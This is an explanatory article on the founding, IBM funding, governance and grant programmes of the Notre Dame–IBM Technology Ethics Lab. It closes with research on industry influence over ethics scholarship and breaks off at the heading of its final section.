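# The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab: founding, IBM funding and leadership

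## The 2020 agreement between Notre Dame and IBM

The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab is a research and grant-making unit at the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university in northern Indiana. The university and IBM founded it jointly and announced it on 30 June 2020, when IBM promised $20 million over ten years. The Lab, which some documents call the Tech Ethics Lab, works in applied ethics, focusing on practical decisions about how to design, use and regulate technology. According to its *2025-2026 Annual Report*, it gives grants to academic teams, pairs Notre Dame faculty with IBM researchers, places graduate students at IBM over the summer and runs a yearly conference in New York. It is governed by a steering committee that represents the two founders equally.

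Most public information about the lab's origins comes from its founders. Notre Dame wrote the announcement, and the local and trade outlets that covered the launch mostly repeated it. The Wall Street Journal added a few details from officials.

### The Technology Ethics Center

Notre Dame first placed the Lab inside the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center (ND-TEC), then nine months old. Notre Dame News' *New Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center to address big questions of emerging* (2019) had announced the centre the previous September, along with a plan to create 15 faculty posts. Sarah Mustillo, dean of the College of Arts and Letters, led the effort. Mark McKenna, a law professor who studies intellectual property and privacy, served as interim director while the university searched for what Mustillo called a "leading authority" to run the centre.

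The centre was small at first, with 16 affiliated faculty members by Saint-Denis's count in *Notre Dame Develops Technology Ethics Center*, an article for the university's student magazine. McKenna told her that the centre would research the ethical problems that new technology creates, work with technology companies, government agencies and nonprofits to develop and apply that research, and teach the subject to students at all levels. The one outside partner Saint-Denis named was the city of South Bend, with which the centre was planning projects on wireless networks. Neither account mentions IBM, but ND-TEC was openly looking for company partners before IBM's money arrived.

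On 30 June 2020, the day the Lab launched, ND-TEC announced that the search for a director had ended with McKenna himself. NDWorks later carried the news as *Law professor Mark McKenna named founding director of Notre Dame's Technology Ethics*. By then Kirsten Martin had joined as Notre Dame's first White Center Professor of Technology Ethics, and the centre had arranged to host three fellows with the university's Institute for Advanced Study. So IBM was putting its name to a unit inside a centre with a new permanent head and very little track record.

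### What IBM wanted from a university

IBM's motives are harder to establish than Notre Dame's, because much of what the company has said about them dates from after the deal. The fullest explanation is a short history in the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *About Us*. In it, the founders say new technologies are moving so fast that they risk losing the trust of the society they are supposed to improve. The history continues, "Industry must prove to the world that we can be responsible". Because this appears on a university's website, the "we" suggests that someone at IBM drafted the passage, or at least that it gives IBM's side of the story. On this account, IBM had the technical knowledge, Notre Dame had the philosophers, and together they could help other organisations with their ethical problems.

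A World Economic Forum article of September 2021, quoted in UMBC's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (2021), gave more everyday reasons. It listed the Lab among several university partnerships through which IBM helps to train future technologists, improve curricula and maintain communication between academia and industry. The Observer's *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna discusses artificial intelligence in ND Forum event* (2024) reported that Krishna, IBM's chief executive, praised the university's students on a visit to the campus in September 2024 and said, "I think we get back a lot more than we give to Notre Dame."

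Public trust, trained graduates and contact with academics are ordinary things for a company to want from a university, and a company that wants them may also be sincerely interested in ethics. The desire for public trust deserves some caution, though, because a company that hopes to restore trust in its industry gains more from research that reassures people than from research that finds fault with the industry's products.

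### The announcement of 30 June 2020

Gibbons (2020) described the terms of the agreement in *Notre Dame, IBM launch Tech Ethics Lab to tackle the ethical implications*, an article for the university's news service. IBM would fund the Lab with $20 million over ten years. The Lab would be "a separate unit" within ND-TEC at Notre Dame. It would study ethical problems in artificial intelligence, machine learning and quantum computing, and bring academics and companies together to produce "evidence-based ethics frameworks". Notre Dame would contribute its growing strength in technology ethics, and IBM its technical expertise and industry connections. Gibbons wrote that the work would matter especially during the coronavirus pandemic and in dealing with the systemic inequality exposed by the debate about racial justice that summer.

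ND-TEC's mission already covered "normative and applied questions", so the "applied research" mentioned in the announcement was not a new kind of work for the university. The Lab gave the applied part of the centre's work its own name and funding. The University of Notre Dame's *Elizabeth M. Renieris appointed founding director of the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics* later called the Lab the centre's "applied research arm".

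Gibbons also wrote that the Lab would "promote models for the ethical application of technology" in the technology sector, business and government. "Models" here means something like patterns that organisations can copy, such as a procedure for checking a product before release, rather than AI models. The Lab's own later history uses the word in the same sense when it refers to "concrete approaches and models" for organisations to use. Neither text gives an example, and many different outputs could have met the 2020 promise.

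McKenna and John E. Kelly III, an executive vice president of IBM, each gave reasons for the partnership. Social TV's *IBM commits $20 million to Notre Dame to launch tech ethics lab* reprinted both statements at length. McKenna wanted research-based standards and practices so that developers would consider a technology's ethical effects throughout its development. He contrasted this with the "ready, fire, aim" approach that he thought developers sometimes took. Mustillo had justified ND-TEC in almost the same terms nine months earlier, saying it would help bring ethical questions into the entire process of innovation.

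Kelly said AI could make the world smarter, healthier and more prosperous, but that its ethical issues were "broader and more complex than those of past transformative technologies". He said ethical considerations were "at the heart of how IBM brings technology into the world" and that the Lab would raise the standing of ethics in the global debate. He presented IBM as having already closed the gap that McKenna described in how the industry works, but a press statement is poor evidence for that. Notre Dame's provost, Thomas Burish, was no more critical. Inside INdiana Business' *Notre Dame, IBM Launch Tech Ethics Lab* quoted him thanking IBM for its "leadership in technology and business ethics", as a university would be expected to do when launching a project with a donor.

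Both founders also promised an affiliated scholars programme, in which Notre Dame faculty would work with academics and others from outside the university.

The Wall Street Journal's report made the plan more concrete. Selvaraj (2020), in *IBM, Notre Dame Launch Lab to Focus on Tech Ethics*, summarised it two days after the launch for a trade site on quantum technology. Two co-directors, whom the founders had not yet named, would lead the Lab. Officials expected dozens of researchers, faculty members and students to take part, and the Lab planned to offer an ethics curriculum to Notre Dame students. The summary also gave two examples of subjects for research:

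- bias in the making and use of facial recognition systems;
- the question of who should have access to quantum computers powerful enough to break encryption.

Much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages depends on mathematical problems, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, that ordinary computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, which would let its owner read other people's secrets, so its maker would have to decide who could use it. IBM builds quantum computers and had sold facial recognition software, so on both subjects the Lab's researchers would be studying choices that their sponsor had faced or might face.

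### IBM's letter on facial recognition

On 8 June 2020, 22 days before the launch, Krishna set out IBM's position on facial recognition in a letter to Senators Cory Booker and Kamala Harris and Representatives Karen Bass, Hakeem Jeffries and Jerrold Nadler. CRN's *Arvind Krishna* reported that IBM published the letter on its website during the nationwide protests over the deaths of George Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor.

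In the letter, IBM (2020) offered to work with Congress on police reform, responsible use of technology, and training and education. Krishna announced that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". He opposed using any such technology, including other vendors' products, for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for a national dialogue on whether and how the police should use facial recognition. He argued that sellers and users of AI systems share a duty to test them for bias, especially in law enforcement, and to have that testing audited and reported.

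The Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center (ND-TEC) shared a Medium story on its website titled *Why IBM decided to halt all facial recognition development*. That headline is broader than Krishna's statement in the letter, which covered only general-purpose software that IBM offered for sale.

The Lab may not have been a follow-up to Krishna's letter, although the dates are close, both texts refer to racial justice, and the Lab's planned subjects included facial recognition bias. Krishna did not mention Notre Dame in the letter, ND-TEC did not mention the Lab when it passed on the story, and the Lab's published histories leave the letter out. Three weeks would also be a very short time for a university and a large company to negotiate a ten-year agreement. The annual report dates the plans for the Lab only to 2020, so the two parties may well have been in talks before the protests began. In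 the letter, IBM did commit itself publicly on one of the Lab's subjects before the Lab opened.

### What the $20 million figure covers

The $20 million over ten years averages $2 million a year. No other annual figure can be calculated from the public terms, and the average may not match what IBM has paid in any given year. The founders have repeated the total many times since 2020, from the launch announcement to the latest annual report, but they do not appear to have published a payment schedule, and the contract does not seem to be public.

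Notre Dame and IBM have also not said how much of the $20 million commitment is cash, and the public terms don't show it. Companies often count staff time, computing or software towards a gift to a university, and IBM could supply all three. If a large share came as IBM services, the Lab would be tied much more closely to IBM's people and products than if it received the full sum in cash, which it could use to hire and fund whomever it liked.

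The documents also differ slightly on who received IBM's commitment. According to the annual report, IBM made it "to Notre Dame", to create a "jointly run" lab, while according to the history on the Lab's website, IBM made it to the Lab. The difference may just be loose drafting. The contract would show who holds the money and whether IBM may stop paying before the ten years are up. A right to stop early would bear directly on the Lab's independence, since researchers who know that a sponsor can withdraw have a reason to avoid annoying it. If the term began at the launch, it runs to the middle of 2030, but the founders have not given a start date.

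Grants make up only part of the Lab's costs. In January 2025, for example, it awarded six research teams a total of $345,000, about a sixth of the yearly average. Staff, fellowships, events and joint projects with IBM must account for some of the rest, but the annual report has no budget showing how much.

### The Lab's audiences

The founders wanted the Lab's work to reach people who make decisions about technology. On its earlier website, the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab named three primary audiences. The first was companies and other organisations in any industry that design, develop, deploy or use AI and other new technologies. The second was lawmakers and policymakers, who write the rules for those technologies and for the organisations responsible for them. The third was academics and researchers, whose theories practitioners and policymakers could build on. The Lab offered to support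 this third group by translating research into practice, encouraging work across disciplines and pointing out where existing research did not meet a practical need.

Below these, the Lab listed three more groups it hoped to support. Students would eventually shape both the technology and the law. Civil society organisations try to hold companies and policymakers to their own stated principles. Shareholders, venture capitalists and other investors can reward or punish a company for its behaviour, and can question both a product and the business model behind it.

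In an early mission statement, the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab said it would support "tangible, applied, and interdisciplinary research projects", form alliances with outside companies, help to develop standards and try to inform law and policy. Its ultimate aim was to steer technology towards "more equity and justice", and it promised to support projects that address the harm new technology does to marginalised people. The Lab also expected to make mistakes and promised to acknowledge them openly.

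The ranking of the audiences fits the 2020 announcement, in which Gibbons said the Lab would promote its models in the technology sector, business and government. It also puts IBM, which designs and sells AI, in the first group the Lab set out to help, and organisations that work to hold such companies to account in the second.

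## Elizabeth Renieris and the first programme, 2021–2022

Notre Dame named Elizabeth M. Renieris the Lab's founding director on 26 January 2021, almost seven months after the launch. Renieris was a lawyer who specialised in data protection, digital identity and the effects of new technology on human rights. She had law degrees from Vanderbilt and the London School of Economics, and fellowships at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy and Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab. She also ran a consultancy, HACKYLAWYER, whose clients had included the World Bank, the UK Parliament and the European Commission.

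Her interest in identity was partly personal. Renieris (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S. House of Representatives Committee on Financial Services*, said she began her career as a lawyer working on cybersecurity policy at the Department of Homeland Security. She later learned that the "OPM hack", a breach of federal personnel records, had exposed her personal information and that of more than 22 million other Americans. More than a decade after starting that job, she was still getting alerts that someone might be using her details.

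When Notre Dame hired Renieris, McKenna, the director of ND-TEC, welcomed her and called the Lab "the primary vehicle" through which the university hoped to engage industry and policymakers. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, also welcomed her and said IBM was committed to "nurturing industry standards that build trust in responsible technology". Renieris soon told Congress that the government should take the lead on standards in her own field.

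### "Applied, relational ethics"

In the same announcement, Renieris promised that the Lab would "focus on applied, relational ethics" and steer technology towards "more equity and justice". The Lab's early mission statement also contains the phrase "more equity and justice", so she probably wrote or shaped the statement. The founders had already called the Lab's work "applied", but "relational" was new, and neither she nor the university explained it.

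Renieris used the word again in her testimony six months later. She called identity "relational" when it is established between a government and a citizen or a business and a customer, and warned that new technology could make it "transactional", a commodity to buy and sell. She returned to the idea in early 2022 in a podcast she hosted for the Lab. According to the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Tech on Earth Episode Transcripts*, she complained that discussions of technology ethics focus much more on individual well-being and values than on "the collective or the social or the interpersonal".

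These remarks suggest that by relational ethics she meant attention to how a technology changes the dealings between people and institutions, including who has power over whom. If an app checks a customer's identity by scanning their face, an engineer might ask whether it stores the scan securely. Renieris would also want to know who can demand the scan, whose photographs the developer used to train the software, and what happens to a customer whom it wrongly rejects. She raised all of these points with Congress, though she did not formally define the term in either place.

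### Talks, a panel and a podcast

The Lab spent much of its first full year on public discussion. According to its *2021 at the Lab*, it joined ND-TEC in running TEC Talks, an online speaker series with seven sessions on misinformation and disinformation in the spring and seven on technology and power in the autumn. ThinkND's *Elizabeth M. Renieris* lists Renieris as a co-moderator of the spring series.

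The Lab's own first event was an April panel called "Ethics in Action". It started from a United Nations count of more than 160 sets of principles for AI ethics and governance worldwide. Speakers from universities, companies, standards bodies, government and civil society discussed how to put such principles into practice. This was a sensible place to start, because another set of principles would have added little and the founders had promised models that organisations could use.

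On the podcast, *Tech on Earth*, Renieris asked what religious and secular traditions could contribute to technology ethics, and pressed her guests for practical examples. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan and moral theologian, described an insulin device that hands over to a doctor when its confidence in its readings falls below a set level. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, talked about "moral debt", the harm that builds up when a society puts off dealing with a moral problem. Her example was MiDAS, which Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. She said that over 75% of its accusations were false for several years, and that the state was still paying for the damage. Amana Raquib, who studies Islamic ethics in Karachi, argued that designers should first ask whether a technology needs to exist.

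Two of the conversations touched on technology companies like IBM, the Lab's sponsor. Tenzin Priyadarshi, a Buddhist monk who runs an ethics centre at MIT, told Renieris that there was "a lot of virtue signaling" among such companies. He thought they should ask themselves whether they were living up to their stories or telling them for the public's benefit. The Lab published his remarks, though the question could apply to any company that pays for an ethics lab. In the other conversation, Benanti named IBM as a signatory of the Rome Call, a statement of AI principles that the Vatican and others had signed in 2020. Renieris did not ask what signing had changed at IBM and turned to Benanti's other work.

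### The testimony of 16 July 2021

Renieris's most detailed public statement as director was her testimony to the AI task force of the House Financial Services Committee. In *House Financial Services Committee Testimony*, McAlee (2021) reported for the Lab that Renieris was one of five witnesses at the online hearing. The others came from the Better Identity Coalition, Women in Identity and two companies, GET Group North America and Shufti Pro. The hearing dealt partly with the Improving Digital Identity Act, a bipartisan bill to set a government-wide policy on digital identity. Renieris stated that the views were her own, so her recommendations were not official positions of the Lab.

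A digital identity is the electronic information a system uses to establish who someone is. Renieris argued that it was becoming critical infrastructure, like energy grids, because banks, hospitals and the grids themselves increasingly depend on it. Her example was the attack on Colonial Pipeline earlier that year, in which the attackers got into an old private network with one stolen password because the network required no second proof of identity. The part of her evidence that the trade press picked up was the claim about infrastructure, which Biometric Update's *Digital ID insiders want to know* quoted before suggesting that digital identity might be closer to a currency.

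She worried about who would own this infrastructure. Apple and Google, which supplied more than 99% of the world's smartphone operating systems, had both recently introduced digital identity wallets. She also objected to how identity companies make money. A company that charges for each digital check earns more when its clients check people more often. By contrast, nobody earns a fee when a customer shows a driving licence to buy alcohol, and the agency that issued it does not usually find out.

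Her criticism of the technology was specific. Software for remote identity checks typically works in three steps:

1. It examines a photograph of a passport or licence for signs of tampering.
2. It compares the face on the document with a selfie or live video.
3. It passes the person if the document looks genuine and the faces match.

Models that compare faces need millions of training images. Renieris pointed out that privacy debates usually concern the person using the tool and leave out the people whose faces were used to build it. Often one company builds the software and another uses it, so a person it wrongly rejects may struggle to find out who is responsible.

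She was harder on blockchain, a record shared across many computers that is hard to alter. Some developers wanted to use it to manage people's credentials. Renieris considered it "an accounting technology", whose permanence and openness suit a ledger but are dangerous for personal information. Data protection law requires organisations to collect little data, keep it briefly and sometimes erase it, but a blockchain copies data across a network and keeps it indefinitely. She added that the ledger could become a single point of failure, a weakness its promoters claimed to have removed.

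These objections stemmed from a disagreement about privacy. Engineers, in her experience, treated it as a mathematical problem of hiding data, such as proving that a customer is over 21 without revealing a date of birth. Lawyers understand it as protection from interference in a person's life. On the legal view, a system can keep all data secret and still harm people, for example by making identification so easy that shops and services start to demand it where they never did before.

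Renieris asked Congress to lead on standards, to provide a public alternative to commercial identity services, as European governments were doing, and to set rules on when anyone may require identification. She opposed a compulsory biometric identity scheme and any single number that would link a person's records across work, health and banking. These requests are in some tension, since a good public system would make identification easier and could encourage the demands for it that she feared. She proposed legal limits to address this, so her case for a public system depends heavily on Congress passing them and someone enforcing them.

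The testimony is modest evidence that IBM's money did not keep the director from criticising the industry. IBM sold blockchain software at the time, and her call for government to lead fit poorly with Montgomery's hopes for industry standards. But the dominant companies she named were Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, and she mentioned IBM only when giving the Lab's name.

### The first call for proposals

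In autumn 2021 the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab invited outside teams to apply for grants for practical, interdisciplinary projects. It set out six themes.

| Theme | What the Lab asked projects to address |
|---|---|
| Scale | The limits of networked technologies, the risks of large data models, and ways to reduce systemic risk or grow safely |
| Automation | Human autonomy, the risks of algorithmic decisions, and how the right to freedom of thought applies to digital technology |
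| Identification | The design of ethical digital ID, scoring and reputation systems, biometrics, and immunity passports |
| Prediction | The ethical limits of prediction, frameworks for using predictive tools, and policies on accountability and recourse |
| Persuasion | When nudging is acceptable, where it becomes manipulation, technologies that act on the brain, and how to avoid "dark patterns", designs that trick users |
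| Adoption | Ethical rules for buying technology, safeguards for public–private projects, and governance and oversight |

Most of the themes are effects of technology on people rather than kinds of technology, so a lawyer, a philosopher and a programmer could all apply under the same one. The themes clearly reflect Renieris's interests, especially identification, which includes much of what she discussed in her testimony. Quantum computing, one of the three technologies the founders named at the launch, is not among the themes.

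The Lab received more than 100 proposals, from every continent except Antarctica. Of these, 46 came from North America, 28 from Africa and 19 from Europe. The number from Africa is high for a competition run by an American university and an American company, and several of the winning projects came from African institutions.

### The awards of January 2022

On 28 January 2022 the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab announced the winners, who would share more than $500,000. The announcement lists 26 projects, an average of about $19,000 each. IBM also counted 26 in its corporate report for 2021, but the Lab's *Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab Announces Award Winners From Second Annual CFP*, from December 2022, gives the number as 27. The Lab had described the original 26 as "recommended for funding", so the final list may have changed, but the Lab has not explained the difference.

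The total was about a quarter of the $2 million a year that IBM's commitment averages. A grant of $19,000 can pay for a few months of one person's time, and the planned deliverables were mostly on that scale. Eight of the 26 teams listed a white paper among them. Others planned something that people could use directly:

- Marianna Ganapini and Enrico Panai proposed a framework for auditing games and social media that nudge children.
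- A team at Simprints, which works on biometrics, planned a handbook on using the technology responsibly in international development.
- Divine Enkando and Narcisse Mbunzama set out to compare digital ID systems in four Central African countries, with a focus on the risks to activists, journalists and aid workers.
- Researchers at the African Centre for Technology Studies planned guidance on using AI to monitor how climate change affects crop yields in Kenya.
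- Three staff members of Outsight International proposed an open dataset for detecting gender bias in algorithms.

Betsy Greytok, IBM's co-director of the Lab, hoped the projects would improve how organisations "maintain public trust in these new solutions". Many of the winners were more concerned with protecting people from the organisations. The Lab expected the teams to finish within the year and promised to make the results available on its website, but in December 2022 it was still saying that links would follow. Two of the projects can be traced to a later publication.

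### BABL AI and the question of what works

BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms and trains auditors, won a grant for a project called "What Really Works?". Ali Hasan, Ben Lange and Shea Brown proposed to study whether the steps organisations take to reduce ethical risks from AI work, and to produce a dashboard and a report on best practices. Their question was one of the more useful in the competition, because companies had been adopting ethics boards, checklists and risk assessments with little evidence that any of them helped.

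*The Current State of AI Governance* (Brown, 2023), published in March 2023, describes a year-long study partly funded by the Lab. The team used surveys, interviews and a literature review to examine which governance tools organisations were using, whether the tools worked and why. Well under half of the organisations that used or developed AI had any formal or substantial way of governing it. Almost all of those that did had finished designing a framework, but on average they were only starting to put it into practice, and they had not yet developed ways to measure whether it worked.

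That last finding limits how well anyone could have answered the original question. If organisations do not measure what their safeguards achieve, interviews and surveys can show which ones they use and what staff think of them, but not whether the safeguards prevent harm. The team still identified some common difficulties, including a shortage of people with the right skills and little contact with outsiders affected by the systems. Brown presented the report as the first stage of a longer effort to track effectiveness.

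BABL AI also had a commercial interest in the subject. In *AI Governance Report & Auditor Training*, an episode of the company's podcast, Lunchtime BABLing, the hosts discussed the report alongside a new certificate programme for AI auditors, due to start that May. BABL AI sells training in metrics and staff skills, so it benefits from a finding that organisations lack both. The finding is still plausible for 2023, but an independent team would be better placed to confirm it.

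### A model law on data loyalty

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog, G.S. Hans and Neil Richards won a grant to draft federal and state legislation imposing a "duty of data loyalty" on companies that hold people's information. Under this duty, which resembles a trustee's duty to a beneficiary, a company entrusted with people's data should not use it against their interests.

*A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2023), published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, contains a model state law. It is very probably a product of the grant. Two of the three grantees wrote it, with Jordan Francis instead of Hans, and they mention that a 2022 federal privacy bill appeared "during this project", which matches the year of the award.

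Richards and Hartzog start from the weakness of American privacy law, which relies largely on "notice and choice". A company publishes a privacy policy, and customers who keep using the service are treated as having agreed to it. Richards and Hartzog think that the notice is often fictional and the choice illusory, and that even a perfect version would leave companies with far more power than their customers. They also think that copying European law would not solve the problem, because European rules rest on fundamental rights to privacy and data protection that the United States Constitution does not provide in the same way. They argue that a duty of loyalty would give American privacy law its own foundation.

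The model law imposes a general duty that forbids a company to act against the best interests of the people who trust it. Narrower, stricter duties under it cover how a company collects data, personalises its services, gives others access to people's data, influences their behaviour and mediates their dealings with one another. A loyal company would, for instance, collect only the data it needs to serve a customer, not extra data that might be profitable later. Individuals could sue over violations.

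Richards and colleagues designed the two layers because some earlier bills were too broad and others too narrow. A general duty can cover abuses that legislators did not foresee, and the specific duties make it clearer what companies must not do. Richards and colleagues also borrowed language from existing bills, including the 2022 one, to make the proposal easier for both parties to support. That bill had a section titled "Duty of Loyalty" but no general duty of the kind they wanted, and Congress did not pass it.

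Richards and Hartzog had been writing about loyalty and privacy for years before the grant, so the Lab did not fund the original idea. At most it helped turn an academic theory into a bill that a legislator could introduce, which is close to what the founders had meant by applied work. The law would restrict technology companies, and one as large as IBM would have reason to study it closely. Renieris and her colleagues could evidently support work that might cost the industry money.

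### Renieris's departure

On 28 October 2021, the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab reported that Renieris had become a senior research associate at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. She remained the Lab's director. She spoke in that role when the Lab announced the awards in January 2022, and introduced herself as director on an early 2022 episode of *Tech on Earth*, in which Benanti described a May 2022 event as upcoming.

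Neither Notre Dame nor IBM appears to have published a notice of Renieris's departure, and its date and reason are unknown. Her Oxford post is weak evidence for either, because she held it alongside the directorship for at least several months and had combined the Lab with other fellowships from the start. Nuno Moniz later became the Lab's managing director, but Garry's *ND-TEC and Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab announce new leadership* gives him a different title from hers, so his appointment does not show when she left.

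MIT Press published her book, *Beyond Data: Reclaiming Human Rights at the Dawn of the Metaverse*. In her 2021 testimony she had previewed its main argument, that keeping data private and secure is not enough to protect the people it concerns. SXSW London's 2026 speaker biography, *Elizabeth Renieris*, lists her positions as the Oxford post, HACKYLAWYER and a role as the first expert-in-residence at the London AI Hub. It leaves out the Lab, and the history on the Lab's website does not name her.

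## How the university and IBM share control

Renieris and her grantees were free to criticise technology companies, but whether later directors and grantees are as free depends on who runs the Lab and picks its projects. Notre Dame and IBM share control through a steering committee, which sets priorities, and two directors, one from each side, who manage the work.

### The steering committee

According to the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *People* page, the two founders co-chair the committee and have three members each.

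| Member | Side | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Meghan Sullivan | Notre Dame | Director of the Ethics Initiative and of the Institute for Ethics and the Common Good (ECG), the Lab's present home |
| David Go | Notre Dame | Vice president and associate provost for academic strategy |
| Jeffrey Rhoads | Notre Dame | Vice president for research |
| Nick Fehring | IBM | Controller |
| Jeffrey Welser | IBM | Chief operating officer of IBM Research and vice president for exploratory science and university collaborations |
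| Betsy Greytok | IBM | Vice president for responsible technology, associate general counsel and co-chair of IBM's AI Ethics Board |

Sullivan is a philosopher, and Go and Rhoads are professors of aerospace and mechanical engineering. A controller is a senior accounting officer, so Fehring's seat suggests that IBM monitors the Lab's spending. Everyone on the committee works for Notre Dame or IBM. Civil society groups, which the Lab once said it hoped to support, have no seat.

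If a motion needs a majority of the six members, it needs four votes, so neither founder can pass one with only its own three members. This equal split prevents IBM from imposing a research agenda and the university from pursuing one that all three IBM members oppose.

The payment terms determine how much a tie would hurt each side. If IBM pays a fixed sum each year regardless of what the committee decides, the university can wait out a disagreement. If IBM releases money only for plans the committee has approved, a tie leaves the Lab short of funds while IBM keeps its money. The founders do not appear to have published the voting rules, and it is unclear whether a chair has a casting vote or which decisions go to the committee.

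### The paired directors

Selvaraj reported that the founders planned from the start to have two co-directors. By January 2022, Greytok, then IBM's vice president for ethics and policy, was co-director with Renieris. Greytok still held the post that December, when the lab quoted her and its associate director, Erin Klawitter.

By January 2025 IBM's director was Sara Berger, a senior research scientist, and Notre Dame's was Nuno Moniz. The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *2024 CFP Projects* (2025), the programme for a campus forum, lists both. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, held a committee seat at the time. Greytok, IBM's former co-director, has since replaced Montgomery and so now helps to oversee Berger.

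Notre Dame and IBM have not always had matching titles at the lab. An earlier version of the lab's *People* page lists Moniz as director and, for IBM, Catherine Quinlan as vice president for AI ethics and Heather Domin as associate director. The founders have not explained how the two directors divide the work or who decides when they disagree.

### The director's job

Much of what is public about the Lab's daily work comes from the University of Notre Dame's *ND-IBM Tech Ethics Lab Director* (2025), a job notice from February of that year. The Lab's director would run its strategy and operations from within ECG and report to the institute's director for research and external engagement, not to IBM. The Lab's director would also set priorities with the steering committee, prepare the committee's agendas and reports, and act as the main liaison with IBM, "ensuring effective communication and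 alignment of interests".

The university's director would draw up the criteria for every call for proposals and lead the selection. Other duties included the budget, contracts and a yearly event whose audience included senior executives. The university did not mention IBM's co-director in the notice and wrote that its own director would "lead all activities of the Lab".

Applicants needed at least five years in corporate administration or leadership. The university called research or academic experience "a plus" and did not require training in ethics. Renieris had combined the post with public advocacy, but the job as advertised was managerial.

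According to the notice, the director was also to meet the needs of "both academic and corporate partners" and serve the public. The university did not say whose interests should come first if they conflict. An employee whose duties include keeping IBM's interests aligned with the university's has a reason to avoid projects that would put the two in conflict, even if nobody at IBM objects.

### Terms for grant recipients

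The grant terms give researchers more independence than the job notice might suggest. For 2025 projects, the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *2024-2025 Call for Proposals* offered up to $60,000 for a year's work. Recipients would own everything they produced, but they had to release it under an open licence and let the Lab post it online with credit. IBM would get no exclusive rights, though it could use the results on the same terms as anyone else.

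The Lab told applicants to contact it before applying if a deliverable might be patentable. It did not explain what would happen next. It may only have wanted to settle how a patent would fit with the open licence, since a patent earns little once everyone has permission to use the invention.

People affiliated with IBM could not apply, and people affiliated with Notre Dame could not lead a project. However, every team had to include at least one Notre Dame faculty member, who could receive up to 20% of the budget. Recipients submitted quarterly progress reports and invoiced for reimbursement of their costs. The packet has no clause allowing IBM or the Lab to approve findings before publication, though recipients' contracts may have contained further terms.

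### Who chooses the projects

The Lab listed five criteria for judging proposals: novelty and significance, engagement with ethical issues, method, quality of writing and use of resources. It did not name the judges. In the January 2025 programme, it said "the Lab's selection committee" had chosen six projects from 99 applications, but again gave no names. The university's director was supposed to lead the process, but IBM staff may have sat on the committee or seen a shortlist.

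The university has possible conflicts of interest too. Moniz was the Notre Dame collaborator on two of the 17 projects in the 2024 round while he was running the Lab. He may have had no part in choosing them, or he may have joined after they were chosen. Under the following year's rules, the Lab offered to find collaborators for teams that had none. Knowing who the judges were and when they had to recuse themselves would settle the question.

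### The objection to company-funded ethics research

Critics of this kind of funding argue that a company can steer ethics research without censoring anyone. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) makes this case by comparing technology companies with the tobacco industry. It includes IBM among the 14 companies it classes as "Big Tech".

Tobacco companies set up a council in the 1950s to fund independent research on smoking and health. It spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and much of the research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers, rather than scientists, usually decided what to fund, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. The companies then cited the funding in court as proof of their social responsibility. The public learned of the motive only when litigation made the files public in 1998.

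Abdalla and Abdalla had no such files for technology companies, so they did not claim that the companies intended to influence academics. They measured how common the funding was, using the published CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received money directly from Big Tech. If past jobs and student funding are included, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie.

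These figures show that the ties are common, but not that they changed anyone's conclusions or that companies single out ethicists. In the same data, 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding (also 58%) had taken Big Tech money. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged that four elite universities may not represent the rest and that the tobacco analogy is imperfect, partly because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. Mohamed Abdalla later described the response to the paper in an interview, *The paper has been very divisive* (Williams, 2021).

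*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) better explains how the influence could work, through a process called "industrial selection". A company finds a field in which honest researchers disagree, funds those whose methods or topics suit it, and does not interfere with their work. Those researchers publish more, get promoted, and review and edit other people's papers, so the field shifts even though nobody has changed their mind. Something similar happened in cardiology, where drug companies backed scientists whose methods tended to make anti-arrhythmic drugs look safe and effective.

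Bak-Coleman and colleagues also worried about sound research that draws attention away from a product, such as studies of how users spread misinformation when the platform's design may matter more. They argue from cases, mostly about Meta, and do not measure how often this happens.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, and that most of those ties were not disclosed. Research with ties was also less likely to be about the effects of platform-wide features. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but the association cannot show whether the money moved researchers towards safer topics or went to people who already preferred them. Either way, the literature contains less work on the companies' own designs.

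The evidence from AI research is less direct:

- *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) puts the share of peer-reviewed papers on language technology with a conflict of interest at one in three, but its authors did not treat a conflict as a problem in itself.
- Industry-funded AI papers increasingly cite one another and neglect unfunded work, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025).
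- Companies' own AI safety research concentrates on testing and alignment before release and pays less attention to problems such as bias in use, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The critics disagree about the remedy. Abdalla and Abdalla wanted to end or severely limit financial relationships between companies and academics. According to VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*, they also suggested that AI ethics become a separate field from computer science, as bioethics is from medicine. Bak-Coleman and colleagues asked for stricter disclosure and more scrutiny of how companies shape a study. They did not want a complete separation, because companies hold data that academics cannot get elsewhere and working with them is one way to get academic ideas into products.

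### Applying the objection to the Lab

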